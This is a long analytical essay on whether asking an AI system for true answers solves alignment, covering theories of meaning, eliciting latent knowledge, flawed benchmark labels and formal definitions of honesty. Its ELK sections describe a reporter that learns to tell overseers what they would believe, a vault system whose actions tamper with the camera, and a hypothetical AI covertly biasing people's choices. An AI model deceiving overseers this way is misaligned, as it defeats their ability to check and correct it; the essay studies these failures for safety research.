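Philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have true answers. Some think that "It would be wrong to dam this river" can be true in the same sense as a claim about copper, while others think it expresses an attitude or is true only relative to someone's values. If the first group is right, the truth argument covers these questions too, although people may never agree on how to verify the answers.

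In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about debate experiments, Michael (2024) rejects the suggestion that people could solve the whole problem of alignment by asking a truthful system what they ought to do. He argues that developers have no suitable feedback for training such answers. He thinks people can agree on reasonable shared norms for truthfulness, so one set of judges can apply them on everyone's behalf, but there is no comparable norm for judging what a particular person wants. People want different things, don't always say what they want, and are often mistaken about what they want.

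Part of the problem is verification, since "Does this resident want the river dammed?" may have a true answer that no judge knows. But if the resident has never thought about dams, they may not have a preference yet, and talking with the system may help create one. Michael suggests that an AI system could help people reflect and then restate what they want, and that it would succeed if the person later agreed that the new statement was better. He accepts that a system could manipulate someone into agreeing. Ruling that out requires a view about which ways of changing a person's mind are legitimate, and the instruction to tell the truth doesn't include one.

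### How far sharpening the question helps

The defender can reply that the questions are at fault and that the asker can fix them. The council could ask whether the average concentration of dissolved copper over the past year was high enough to kill young trout. The patient could mention that they drive a bus. An overseer who wants an experiment could list five designs and ask which would detect dishonesty most often for under £10,000. Each revised question is much more likely than the original to have a single true answer.

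This reply is strong when the asker knows the field. A water chemist would know to distinguish dissolved copper from total copper, and an annual average from a brief peak after heavy rain. A councillor who has never heard of these distinctions won't notice that the question leaves them open. The system could list them, but rivers differ in countless ways, so it would have to choose which distinctions matter, and that choice depends on what the council is trying to do.

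A layperson can often avoid the technical distinctions by asking about an outcome they care about. "If my children swim here every day this summer, will the water make them ill?" doesn't mention copper, averages or peaks, but the answer depends on whichever of these affect the children. The question is still somewhat vague, for example about how mild a rash counts as being ill, but a parent can settle that without studying chemistry. Asking about outcomes probably makes a large share of everyday questions specific enough to have a correct answer, including some whose answers contain terms the asker doesn't understand.

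Asking for the true answer works less well when the asker needs the field's distinctions to say what they want. Suppose an overseer who has never distinguished honesty from truthfulness asks an AI system for an experiment to find out whether a model "tells the truth". The system designs a test that compares the model's answers with known facts. This test will fail a model that sincerely repeats a common mistake and pass one that lies only about things nobody can check. The overseer has no reason to ask for a different experiment, because this one does what they asked for.

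## Whether an overseer can ask for truths they do not understand

An overseer who asks for the true answer may get it in words they have never seen. Suppose they ask why a patient's lung tumour has grown so slowly, and the system replies, "The tumour shows lepidic growth." By the T-schema, this reply is true if and only if the tumour shows lepidic growth. The overseer can write that condition down without knowing what "lepidic" means, simply by copying the word, but they still won't know what the system has told them. (Pathologists use the word for tumour cells that spread along the existing walls of the lung's air sacs.)

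### Field's restriction

Hartry Field, a leading deflationist, built this limit into his theory in "Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content" (1994). Bar-On and Simmons, in *Deflationism*, report that on Field's view a person can meaningfully call an utterance true only if they understand it. "True" then means roughly "true as I understand it", and calling a sentence true adds nothing to what the person would think by using the sentence themselves. Someone who understands "snow is white" can't coherently doubt that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But an overseer who doesn't know the word "lepidic" can't form the matching thought about a reply that uses it. They therefore can't meaningfully apply Field's purely disquotational "true", which only cancels quotation marks, to the system's reply.

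On the purely disquotational account, people understand the claim that a statement is true only if they understand the statement. This is awkward for the truth argument, because the overseer wants to demand truth before hearing the answer. Bar-On and Simmons give the example of someone who speaks no Russian but believes, on other people's authority, that Dmitri is always right. This person says "What Dmitri says is true" and seems to understand their own remark, but on the disquotational account they don't, because they don't understand what Dmitri said. Bar-On and Simmons think this is far from the ordinary notion of truth. People who know no ancient Greek say that most of what Socrates said was true, and English speakers accept that there are true English sentences they can't understand.

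Field offers his notion of truth as a starting point, to keep as long as it serves people's practical and theoretical purposes. An overseer clearly needs a broader notion, and Horwich's minimalism provides one by applying "true" to propositions, which can be expressed in any language. For Horwich, understanding the word consists in being disposed to accept any instance of "the proposition that p is true if and only if p". The word therefore keeps its meaning even for propositions that the speaker can't formulate. On this view, "give the true answer" covers the reply about lepidic growth.

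But the overseer may still be unable to tell which proposition a reply expresses. Horisk (2005), in *What Should Deflationism Be When It Grows Up?*, discusses people who say "Boyle's Law is true" without being able to state the law. It can be worded as "at a fixed temperature, an ideal gas's pressure times its volume is constant" or as "at a fixed temperature, an ideal gas's pressure varies inversely with its volume". To count both as Boyle's Law, somebody has to group sentences by meaning, and Horisk argues that disquotationalists aren't entitled to do this. Similarly, an overseer who receives two answers in an unfamiliar vocabulary can require both to be true, but can't tell whether the second repeats, adds to or contradicts the first.

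### Borrowing words from experts

People often use words for things they can't recognise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he had the same idea of both trees. But when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other people in his community could tell the two apart. Putnam (1973) called this the division of linguistic labour. A speaker can learn what a word means without learning how to recognise what it applies to. If Putnam had asked whether the tree in his garden was an elm, the correct answer would have depended on what kind of tree it was, not on whether he could identify it.

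The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the point in 1979 to people who misunderstand a word. In his example, a man has had arthritis in his wrists for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge argued that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, even though he partly misunderstood the word. If his community had also used "arthritis" for aches in the thigh, the same man with the same sensations would have had a true belief about a different condition.

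On Putnam's account, an overseer who found the word "lepidic" in a leaflet can ask whether a tumour shows lepidic growth, and the question has a definite answer. Some philosophers reject this account and hold that what a speaker means by a word depends on the speaker's own understanding. Even if they are right, the overseer can ask, "Does this tumour show what pathologists call lepidic growth?" Deference to experts is therefore a good answer to Field's restriction in any subject that has human experts.

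Asking for the true answer doesn't help an overseer when there are no experts. Suppose a system trained on millions of scans sorts nodules in a way no radiologist does, and names one of its groups "type K". If it later puts an odd-looking nodule in that group, nobody can tell whether it has made a mistake or has only shown what "type K" covers.

The overseer could fix the meaning with samples, by stipulating that type K is whatever kind of growth these ten nodules share. Putnam thought that "water" worked rather like this in 1750, before anyone knew its chemical composition. People applied the word to the stuff in their rivers and lakes, and it referred to whatever had the same underlying nature, which turned out to be H₂O. This works when the samples have one important thing in common. The ten nodules might share several, such as a gene, a growth rate and a texture on the scan, and a new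 nodule might have only some of them.

### "Plus" and "quus"

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave an extreme version of this problem, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose somebody asks this person for 68 + 57. The correct answer is 125 if they have always meant *plus* by "+", and 5 if they have always meant *quus*. Their past answers can't settle which they meant, because the two functions agree on every sum they have done. Even correct answers for all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 would fit both functions. Nor does it help if they say that they learned to add by counting two heaps together, because "count" could have an odd meaning too, on which counting a combined heap gives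 5 if either of the original heaps contained 57 things or more.

The same question arises for a trained system, because any finite set of agreed cases fits more than one concept. A model that passes all 3,249 tests may have learned either function. Testing it on 68 + 57 can rule out quus, but not a function that differs from addition only above 1,000. Similarly, suppose that every nodule with a confirmed diagnosis came from a heavy smoker over 55. The labels would fit both "malignant" and "malignant in a heavy smoker over 55, or larger than 8 mm in anyone else" equally well.

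The American philosopher David Lewis replied in 1983 that some concepts are better candidates for meaning than others. He distinguished natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "motley or disjointed" ones. When a person's use of a word fits both kinds, the word means the natural one. Adding is more natural than "quadding", so the person means *plus*.

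This is a good practical reply for trained systems, because learning methods tend to favour simple patterns. It would be surprising if a model treated 57 as an exception when none of its examples did. Kripke objected that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact but does not explain what the fact is. That objection matters less to a developer, who wants to know what the model will answer next. It would also apply to every human conversation about elms, so it gives no special reason to distrust an AI system. The practical difficulty is that the simplest pattern in the checked cases may not be the one the overseer had in mind.

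### When the system's concepts differ from the overseer's

Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, described a way this could happen in 2021. People think of a room as containing objects that move around. A system might instead represent many small parts that can join and separate, or classify plants without a category that matches "tree". To answer "How many trees are in the garden?", it would have to translate from its own picture of the world into the human one. Christiano compares two ways of doing this:

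- **Direct translation:** from its observations, the system works out what is happening in its own terms, translates the result into human terms, and answers from that.
- **Copying the human inference:** the system works out what a person would conclude from the same observations, and answers from that.

Direct translation and copying the human inference give the same answers as long as the observations are reliable. Suppose somebody has hacked a security camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The system has noticed the hack, but the overseer sees only the video. If someone asks "Is there a cat in the room?", direct translation gives "no" and copying the human inference gives "yes".

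Christiano worried that the second method might also be simpler to learn. It requires a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see, whereas direct translation requires a dictionary between two pictures of the world, which could be very complicated. If the second method is simpler, a preference for simple patterns, which helped with *plus*, would lead to the wrong answer about the cat. He was not confident in this argument and didn't claim that human thought works as neatly as his model. He offered it as a case that existing training methods might not handle.

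The example also makes it harder to say what an honest answer is. An honest system says what it believes, but a system without the concept "tree" has no belief that is already about trees. Its honest answer would presumably be the direct translation of what it does believe, but sometimes no translation is exact. Suppose the system detects a few unusual bacteria in Alice's lungs that will never make her ill, and it is asked whether Alice is sick. If it can only say "yes" or "no", two reasonable translations could give different answers without misreporting what the system found. Christiano thought it would be better for the system to describe the complication, even if it couldn't explain everything it knew.

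Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training does not address this difficulty, because in their mathematical model every question is about a variable that also exists in the model of the environment.

### How much phlogiston left the candle?

People can see both sides of the mismatch in the history of chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. They said that a candle goes out under a jar because the air inside can absorb no more phlogiston. Modern chemists say that the wax combines with oxygen from the air. Burning 7 grams of paraffin wax completely uses about 24 grams of oxygen and produces about 22 grams of carbon dioxide and 9 grams of water vapour.

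Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist asked a modern AI system, "How much phlogiston left the candle?" The system could reject the question, translate it or reinterpret it.

| Response | Possible answer | What the chemist might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | "None, because phlogiston doesn't exist." | The candle gave nothing off |
| Translate | "The wax combined with 24 grams of oxygen." | Oxygen is a new name for phlogiston |
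| Reinterpret | "The candle became 7 grams lighter." | The candle released 7 grams of phlogiston |

All three answers are true, and a system that believed them could honestly give any of them. If the chemist insists on having the question answered as worded, the T-schema supports rejection, because "Seven grams of phlogiston left the candle" is true only if 7 grams of phlogiston left the candle, and none did. But rejection is the least informative answer, especially for someone who can see the candle shrinking.

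Translation keeps more of what the chemist knew. Phlogiston theory correctly treated burning and the rusting of metals as similar processes, which modern chemists would describe as combining with oxygen. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that some of the old vocabulary referred to real things. When Joseph Priestley described how it felt to breathe "dephlogisticated air", he was talking about oxygen, because that was the gas he had breathed. But a translation that works for one sentence may fail for the next. The chemist asked about something that left the candle, while the oxygen came from the air and combined with the wax.

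Reinterpreting the question requires guessing why the chemist asked it. Someone weighing candles would want the 7 grams, but that answer, though true, would be useless to someone trying to keep a flame alight in a closed room, who would want to know how much air the flame needs.

The best reply would probably combine all three, by saying that there is no phlogiston, explaining oxygen briefly and giving both weights. A patient chemist could learn enough in an afternoon to follow this. But a rater who believed in phlogiston might well mark "none" as wrong and "7 grams of phlogiston" as right. Today's overseers may also use concepts that refer to nothing real, and they can't list them, because such a concept looks like any other to the people who use it.

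### Asking about consequences

As with the polluted river, overseers can avoid much of this trouble by asking about outcomes in words they already understand. "Will the flame go out within a minute if I put this jar over the candle?" means the same thing to both chemists, and either of them could check the answer.

Christiano gives a more ambitious version of this reply. He imagines a system that plans to use tiny machines of a kind people have no concept of. The machines slightly alter seemingly random events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. In human terms everything looks normal, and the people appear to be in control. But people do understand what it means for something to bias a choice. A system that planned this effect, or knew enough to prevent it, would have to understand the bias, so in principle it could report the bias without explaining the machines.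 Christiano tentatively concludes that mismatched concepts aren't a fundamental obstacle, because events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand.

This is convincing for many practical decisions, provided the overseer asks about the event itself and not the evidence for it. "Will next year's scan look clear?" is easier to check than "Will the cancer be gone?", but if the scanner is faulty, the true answer to the first question could be "yes" while the patient is still ill. The overseer also has to know which consequences to ask about, and few people would think to ask whether something was biasing them towards paperclips. The overseer could instead ask, "Will this plan have any effect that I would object to if I understood it?" That question covers the machines, but its answer depends on how the overseer comes to understand the plan, and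 the machines might influence that too.

An overseer who can ask about consequences still needs explanations. In the 1840s, before doctors knew about bacteria, a surgeon could have asked, "What could I change so that fewer of my patients die?" A good system would have told him to wash his hands in a chlorine solution. If he then asked why, the true answer would have been about bacteria, a concept he lacked. Without that concept, he wouldn't have known to disinfect his instruments too, and would have had to ask about every other part of the operation separately.

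Some questions have no consequences that the asker could describe. Suppose a system invents a new kind of mathematical object and claims that every such object has a certain property. The claim may be definite and yet have no practical consequences. An overseer could ask whether a proof of it exists, but to understand the claim, they would first have to learn the new concept.

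## Whether labels can come from the world instead of a rater

The claim that labels always record a rater's criteria is hardest to defend when there is no rater. If a program crashes when it runs, the crash itself can be the label, and no expert has to judge the code. But somebody still wrote the test and decided that passing it counts as success.

People can influence labels by choosing the question, which they do in every dataset, and by deciding the answer for each item. They have much less say in the individual answers, and sometimes none, when the label comes from an outcome, a test or a proof.

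### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists commonly grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago and based on white British patients. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or their knees may have damage that the grade doesn't reflect. A model trained to reproduce the grades can't help decide between these explanations, because it will learn to ignore anything in the X-ray that doesn't affect the grade.

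In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict knee pain from X-rays, using the patients' own reports as labels. The patients had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and the pain score for each knee came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as fully straightening the leg. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295. They then calculated how much of the difference in pain between groups remained after adjusting for the radiologists' grade or for the network's prediction.

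| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | After adjusting for the grade | After adjusting for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's prediction for 43%, so the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it wasn't simply recognising a patient's race.

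The patients' pain shaped these labels, but so did many human choices. Somebody wrote the questionnaire, and each patient had to turn a sensation into an answer, so two people with the same pain might answer differently. The researchers also chose which patients to include in the training set. When they removed all Black patients, the prediction accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size. They also still relied partly on radiology, since they tuned the network to predict 19 radiological features as well, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

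The patients were in a sense raters too, but a patient is in a much better position than a radiologist to know whether the knee hurts. Their reports are less useful for other questions. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain (the grade explained 10%), so a doctor who wanted to know how badly a joint had worn would need a different label. The researchers also couldn't say which features of the knee the network was using.

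Such labels are harder to get than experts' opinions. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, every hospital's imaging system holds X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's experience of pain are much harder to find.

### Health costs instead of health needs

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, which uses the knee study as a philosophical case study, also mentions an earlier study in which an outcome label put Black patients at a disadvantage. In that 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints the study. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

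The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill, because Black patients have less access to care. At any given risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

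This bias came from mistakenly treating the answers to a question about money as answers to a question about health, not from any rater's opinion of individual patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one received $9,000 of treatment while the other could rarely get an appointment and received $3,000. Both figures are true answers to "What did this patient's care cost?" A system that predicted both perfectly would still rank the person who couldn't get an appointment as less in need.

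Even with perfect labels for illness, people would still have had to decide whether illness was the right thing to predict. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare note that such algorithms also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. This may be false for someone whose illness extra care can't improve. To learn whom the programme will help, an overseer would need to compare what happens to similar patients with and without it.

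Labels from outcomes can therefore avoid a rater's mistakes about individual patients, but they don't protect against a developer's mistake about which outcome matters.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Forecasts are useful as training or test questions because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster makes the prediction, and the event supplies it later. To turn the event into a label, somebody has to write *resolution criteria*, rules that state what counts as "yes", by what date and on whose evidence.

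In 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July* reproduces the rules. "Yes" required an authentic photograph or video of him in a suit, taken and released between 22 May and 30 June. The evidence would be "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules covered AI-generated images but didn't define a suit.

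Zelenskyy, who usually dresses in a military style, then appeared at a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that even a Polymarket account called the outfit a suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that a New York Post headline did too, and explains how the market settled such questions. Users proposed an answer through a service called UMA and staked assets on it, and others could stake assets to challenge it. The first proposed answer was "yes".

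Supporters of "yes" argued that media outlets had widely described the outfit as a suit. DL News quotes a UMA community member saying on Discord that the rules depended on what the media believed, not what users believed. Opponents argued that the blazer was too stylised to count. UMA had also decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the answer changed to "no" after nine days of disputes, in a market with a total trading volume of $242 million.

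The jacket and the photographs came from the world, but people decided what "suit" meant, which outlets were credible and what counted as a consensus among them. The outfit may have been a borderline case, with no true answer to whether it was a suit. It was clearer whether the press called it a suit, and the reports were considerable evidence for "yes". But the label recorded how the dispute ended, so a forecaster who had predicted the outfit and every headline correctly could still have lost the bet.

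In other disputes, people are unsure what happened. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as supreme leader of Iran by 28 February. Traders had bet more than $115 million and were still arguing about the timeline of the attack days later. People could disagree about the word "out", but the time of his death didn't depend on the rules or on who stood to gain from them.

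People who write forecasting questions can avoid many of these arguments by naming a measurement, such as the rainfall recorded at a particular weather station in June. They still choose the station and the month, but if the gauge works, the label depends on the rain.

### What software tests check

Developers can label computer code by running it. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change without seeing the tests. The change counts as correct only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

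The test result depends on how the code behaves, so a tired or lenient grader can't affect it. But SWE-bench took its tests from each project's own fix, and a test that suits one fix may reject another that works equally well. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

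OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review had missed many flawed tasks. The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

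The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, the description called for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description. A model could therefore meet every requirement in the description and still fail because it had chosen another name.

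A further 18.8% had tests that checked more than the task description covered. For example, one repair had fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. The tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described problem correctly and still failed.

These percentages apply to tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so they don't show that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and some tasks outside the audit may also have flaws. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass, because o3 would probably have passed them. OpenAI had an interest in the finding, since the tests had been marking its own models wrong, but it published examples that other programmers can check.

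OpenAI also found that some of the tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1. The critics' point about criteria applies well here, because the model passed partly by using information from training about what the tests would require, which wasn't in the description.

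OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found breaking issues in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### What a proof checker confirms

A software test tries a program on a few cases, but a formal proof can cover infinitely many. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, selected the problems with help from the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four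 other models solved none.

This is the clearest exception to the claim that labels always record a rater's view of the answer. No human was known to have solved any of the 68 problems as of August 2026, so when the checker accepted GPT-6 Astra's proof of one conjecture and its counterexample to another, the results couldn't have come from an answer key or a panel's opinion. Bloom judged which problems were worth solving, a choice Epoch calls highly subjective, but his judgment had no effect on whether the conjectures were true.

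The checker confirms that the proof establishes the *formal* statement, but not that this statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody writes Goldbach's conjecture in Lean but forgets the condition "greater than 2". The statement then also covers 2, which isn't the sum of two primes, so a system could disprove it in a few lines. The checker would be right to accept the disproof, but nobody would have learned anything about Goldbach's conjecture.

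Epoch's confidence in the results depends on the problems having been formalised correctly. It took the formal statements for 50 of the problems from a Google project. AI systems wrote the other 18, which passed Epoch's initial review, but Epoch's staff aren't Lean experts and were seeking further review. Epoch also assumes that Lean has bugs, though it expects them to cause false results only very rarely.

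Even so, a proof checker greatly reduces what people have to judge. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. To trust the result, a person needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though an overseer who doesn't know the field may still be unable to do this.

### Whether corrections show that labels answer to something

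Epoch also maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted and that a computer marks against stored answers. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. On 12 June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

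Epoch and OpenAI revised or abandoned their labels because they thought those labels had marked good answers wrong or failed to match the question. This suggests that whether a label is correct depends on something beyond the people who first wrote it. If the stored answer defined the correct one, it could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to investigate when a model disagreed with it, because the model would simply be mistaken.

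Critics reply that each correction only applies another criterion. Engineers decided which tests were too narrow, and Epoch's reviewers decided which problems had errors. Högberg and colleagues encourage developers to consider how often a ground truth might need revising, and to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. A critic could go further and say that the new FrontierMath is no closer to the truth than the old one, and only reflects what a later group of people accepted.

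This is a fair description of some revisions. The hospital relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" without discovering anything new about hearts. The label for Zelenskyy's outfit changed from "suit" to "not a suit", although the jacket stayed the same.

But the reply doesn't explain every case. Suppose an answer key gives 12 as the number of whole-number solutions to an equation, and somebody finds a thirteenth. The key's author can substitute it into the equation and see that it works. The author's criterion is still to count the solutions, and the label changes only because the author had applied that criterion wrongly.

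A revised label therefore corrects a mistake if a fact about the item, such as a thirteenth solution or a biopsy, would be enough to persuade someone who accepts the old label. If that person would have to adopt a new definition or purpose, the revision changes the question. The failed `get_annotation` test involves both. It worked within its own project, where the function had that name, but became a bad test when people used it for a new purpose, grading solutions written from the description alone. However, anyone can run a differently named function to establish whether it makes the tool read type hints, which is a matter of fact.

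Mathematicians' agreement on what a solution is doesn't determine how many solutions the equation has, even though the critic can reply that the thirteenth counts only because of that agreement. If people who have never met keep finding the same 13 solutions, the simplest explanation is that the equation has 13. The argument is much weaker for labels such as "positive remark", where later raters may disagree with earlier ones without anyone finding a mistake.

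A correction can also be wrong. The new FrontierMath may still contain errors that both the AI systems and the human reviewers missed, and SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to correct SWE-bench. A developer who has seen several corrected benchmarks fail has good reason to doubt the latest one, but that doubt makes sense only if there is a fact that the labels might not match.

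## What a model learns from true and mistaken labels

Suppose a question is clear and has one true answer, the overseer wants only the truth, and somebody can check each answer the model gives in training. More than one rule can still fit the checked examples. Developers also want to rely on the model's answers to other questions, including some that nobody can check, and those answers depend on which rule the model learned. The argument for asking for the true answer implies that verification should be the only remaining problem, so it leaves out the problem of which rule the model learns.

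### Two ways to answer questions about a diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by controlling many locks, traps and other devices. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good only because the actions would interfere with the camera, so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The system must have represented the interference somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. The developers would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

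To do this, they add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions in ordinary language and can use the system's internal calculations. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope it will answer honestly in complicated ones. The earlier example of the hacked camera and the cat described two policies (rules for choosing an answer), and the reporter could learn either one. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that translates what the system has inferred the *direct translator*, and one that gives the conclusion a person would draw from the video and the list of actions the *human simulator*. Friedl and colleagues prefer the broader term *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator might be a test or a program instead of a person.

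If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the human simulator wrongly answers that it is there. The system has already inferred that the diamond is gone, but the simulator doesn't use that inference. Making the system more capable therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and could make it imitate human judgement more accurately.

### Training on 10,000 labels

Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 scans that raters have labelled "malignant" or "benign", and the model can tell from each scan which label is true. The raters got 500 labels wrong. Of these, 300 are random slips, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button. The other 200 are predictable because the raters always mistake a certain kind of scar for cancer, and the model can learn to recognise that scar.

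A fully truthful policy disagrees with all 500 wrong labels. An evaluation simulator gives the label the raters would most likely give. It can't predict the 300 slips, but it reproduces the 200 predictable errors.

| | Truthful policy | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements over random slips | 300 | 300 |
| Disagreements over predictable errors | 200 | 0 |
| Total disagreements | 500 | 300 |
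| Agreement with the labels | 95% | 97% |
| True answers | 100% | 98% |

Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator, even though the truthful policy gives more true answers. A test on new scans labelled by the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would misread the same kind of scar and the simulator would again score about 97%.

A model could also memorise all 10,000 labels, slips included, but this wouldn't help it with new scans, because the slips follow no pattern. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving vision-language models, cites a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues that errors unrelated to the input leave the best policy unchanged, even when they are fairly common. It contrasts these with errors that coincide with a model's own mistakes, which further training reinforces.

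The example shows why random errors do less harm. If raters mislabel 3% of scans of every kind, the true answer is still the best prediction of the label. For the scars, the best prediction is the wrong answer, because raters misread most of them. If they misread only 40% of the scars, a model that had to give a single answer would do best by answering "benign", which would match 60% of the labels. So a predictable error favours a false answer only when it is more common than the correct verdict.

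If the raters had learned to recognise the scar before they started, they would not have made the 200 predictable errors. Both policies' answers would then differ from the labels only on the 300 slips, and each policy would give 10,000 true answers. Training on these labels would not favour either policy, but the two could still give different answers about a rare tumour that the raters have never seen.

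Christiano and colleagues argue that training favors the human simulator if the human ever makes a mistake, and that the two policies have identical loss if the human never does. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, compares the second case to a coin flip.

### Drawing training as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to turn this informal argument into theorems. In these diagrams, circles represent facts about the world, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides.

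In their weather example, an AI system receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions. Sunshine influences these measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements. It has no arrow from sunshine to the reward because the developers have no record of the sunshine. Similarly, a reward couldn't depend directly on Neptune's position before Galle observed it.

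Another of their examples includes the evaluator in the diagram. A model reads a piece of code and predicts whether it is correct, and a human engineer judges the code. The main variables are:

- Y, whether the code is correct;
- D, the model's answer;
- E, the engineer's verdict;
- U, the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

When the code is simple, the engineer can see whether it works, so E matches Y. But somebody might later give the model code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. E would then be only the engineer's best guess about Y.

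The theorems are about *robustly capable* agents, Friedl and colleagues' term for agents that earn the highest possible expected reward under a range of conditions. For example, suppose the weather system's reward depends on the actual wind, and the system learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A robustly capable system would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. No real system adapts this perfectly, so the theorems describe an ideal.

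### When honest answers are true

To define truthfulness and honesty, Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for how the world works and another for how the agent takes it to work. Truthfulness depends only on the world:

D = y is truthful if and only if Y = y

Honesty depends on the probabilities in the agent's own model, written Pr_A:

D = y is honest if and only if, for every possible answer ŷ, Pr_A(Y = y, given what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ, given what the agent observes)

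An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to "malignant" and 30% to "benign", "malignant" is the honest answer even if the tumour is benign. The definition doesn't require the model to express its uncertainty, so "malignant" would still be honest at 51%, although a doctor who gave that answer without mentioning the uncertainty would mislead most patients. An agent counts as honest only if it gives honest answers under all conditions.

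Friedl and colleagues use football referees to illustrate two reasons why an honest answer may be false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats their call when they are wrong. Nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has the information he needs, because his linesmen are always right, but he mistakenly believes that somebody has bribed them, so he ignores their report and makes the wrong call.

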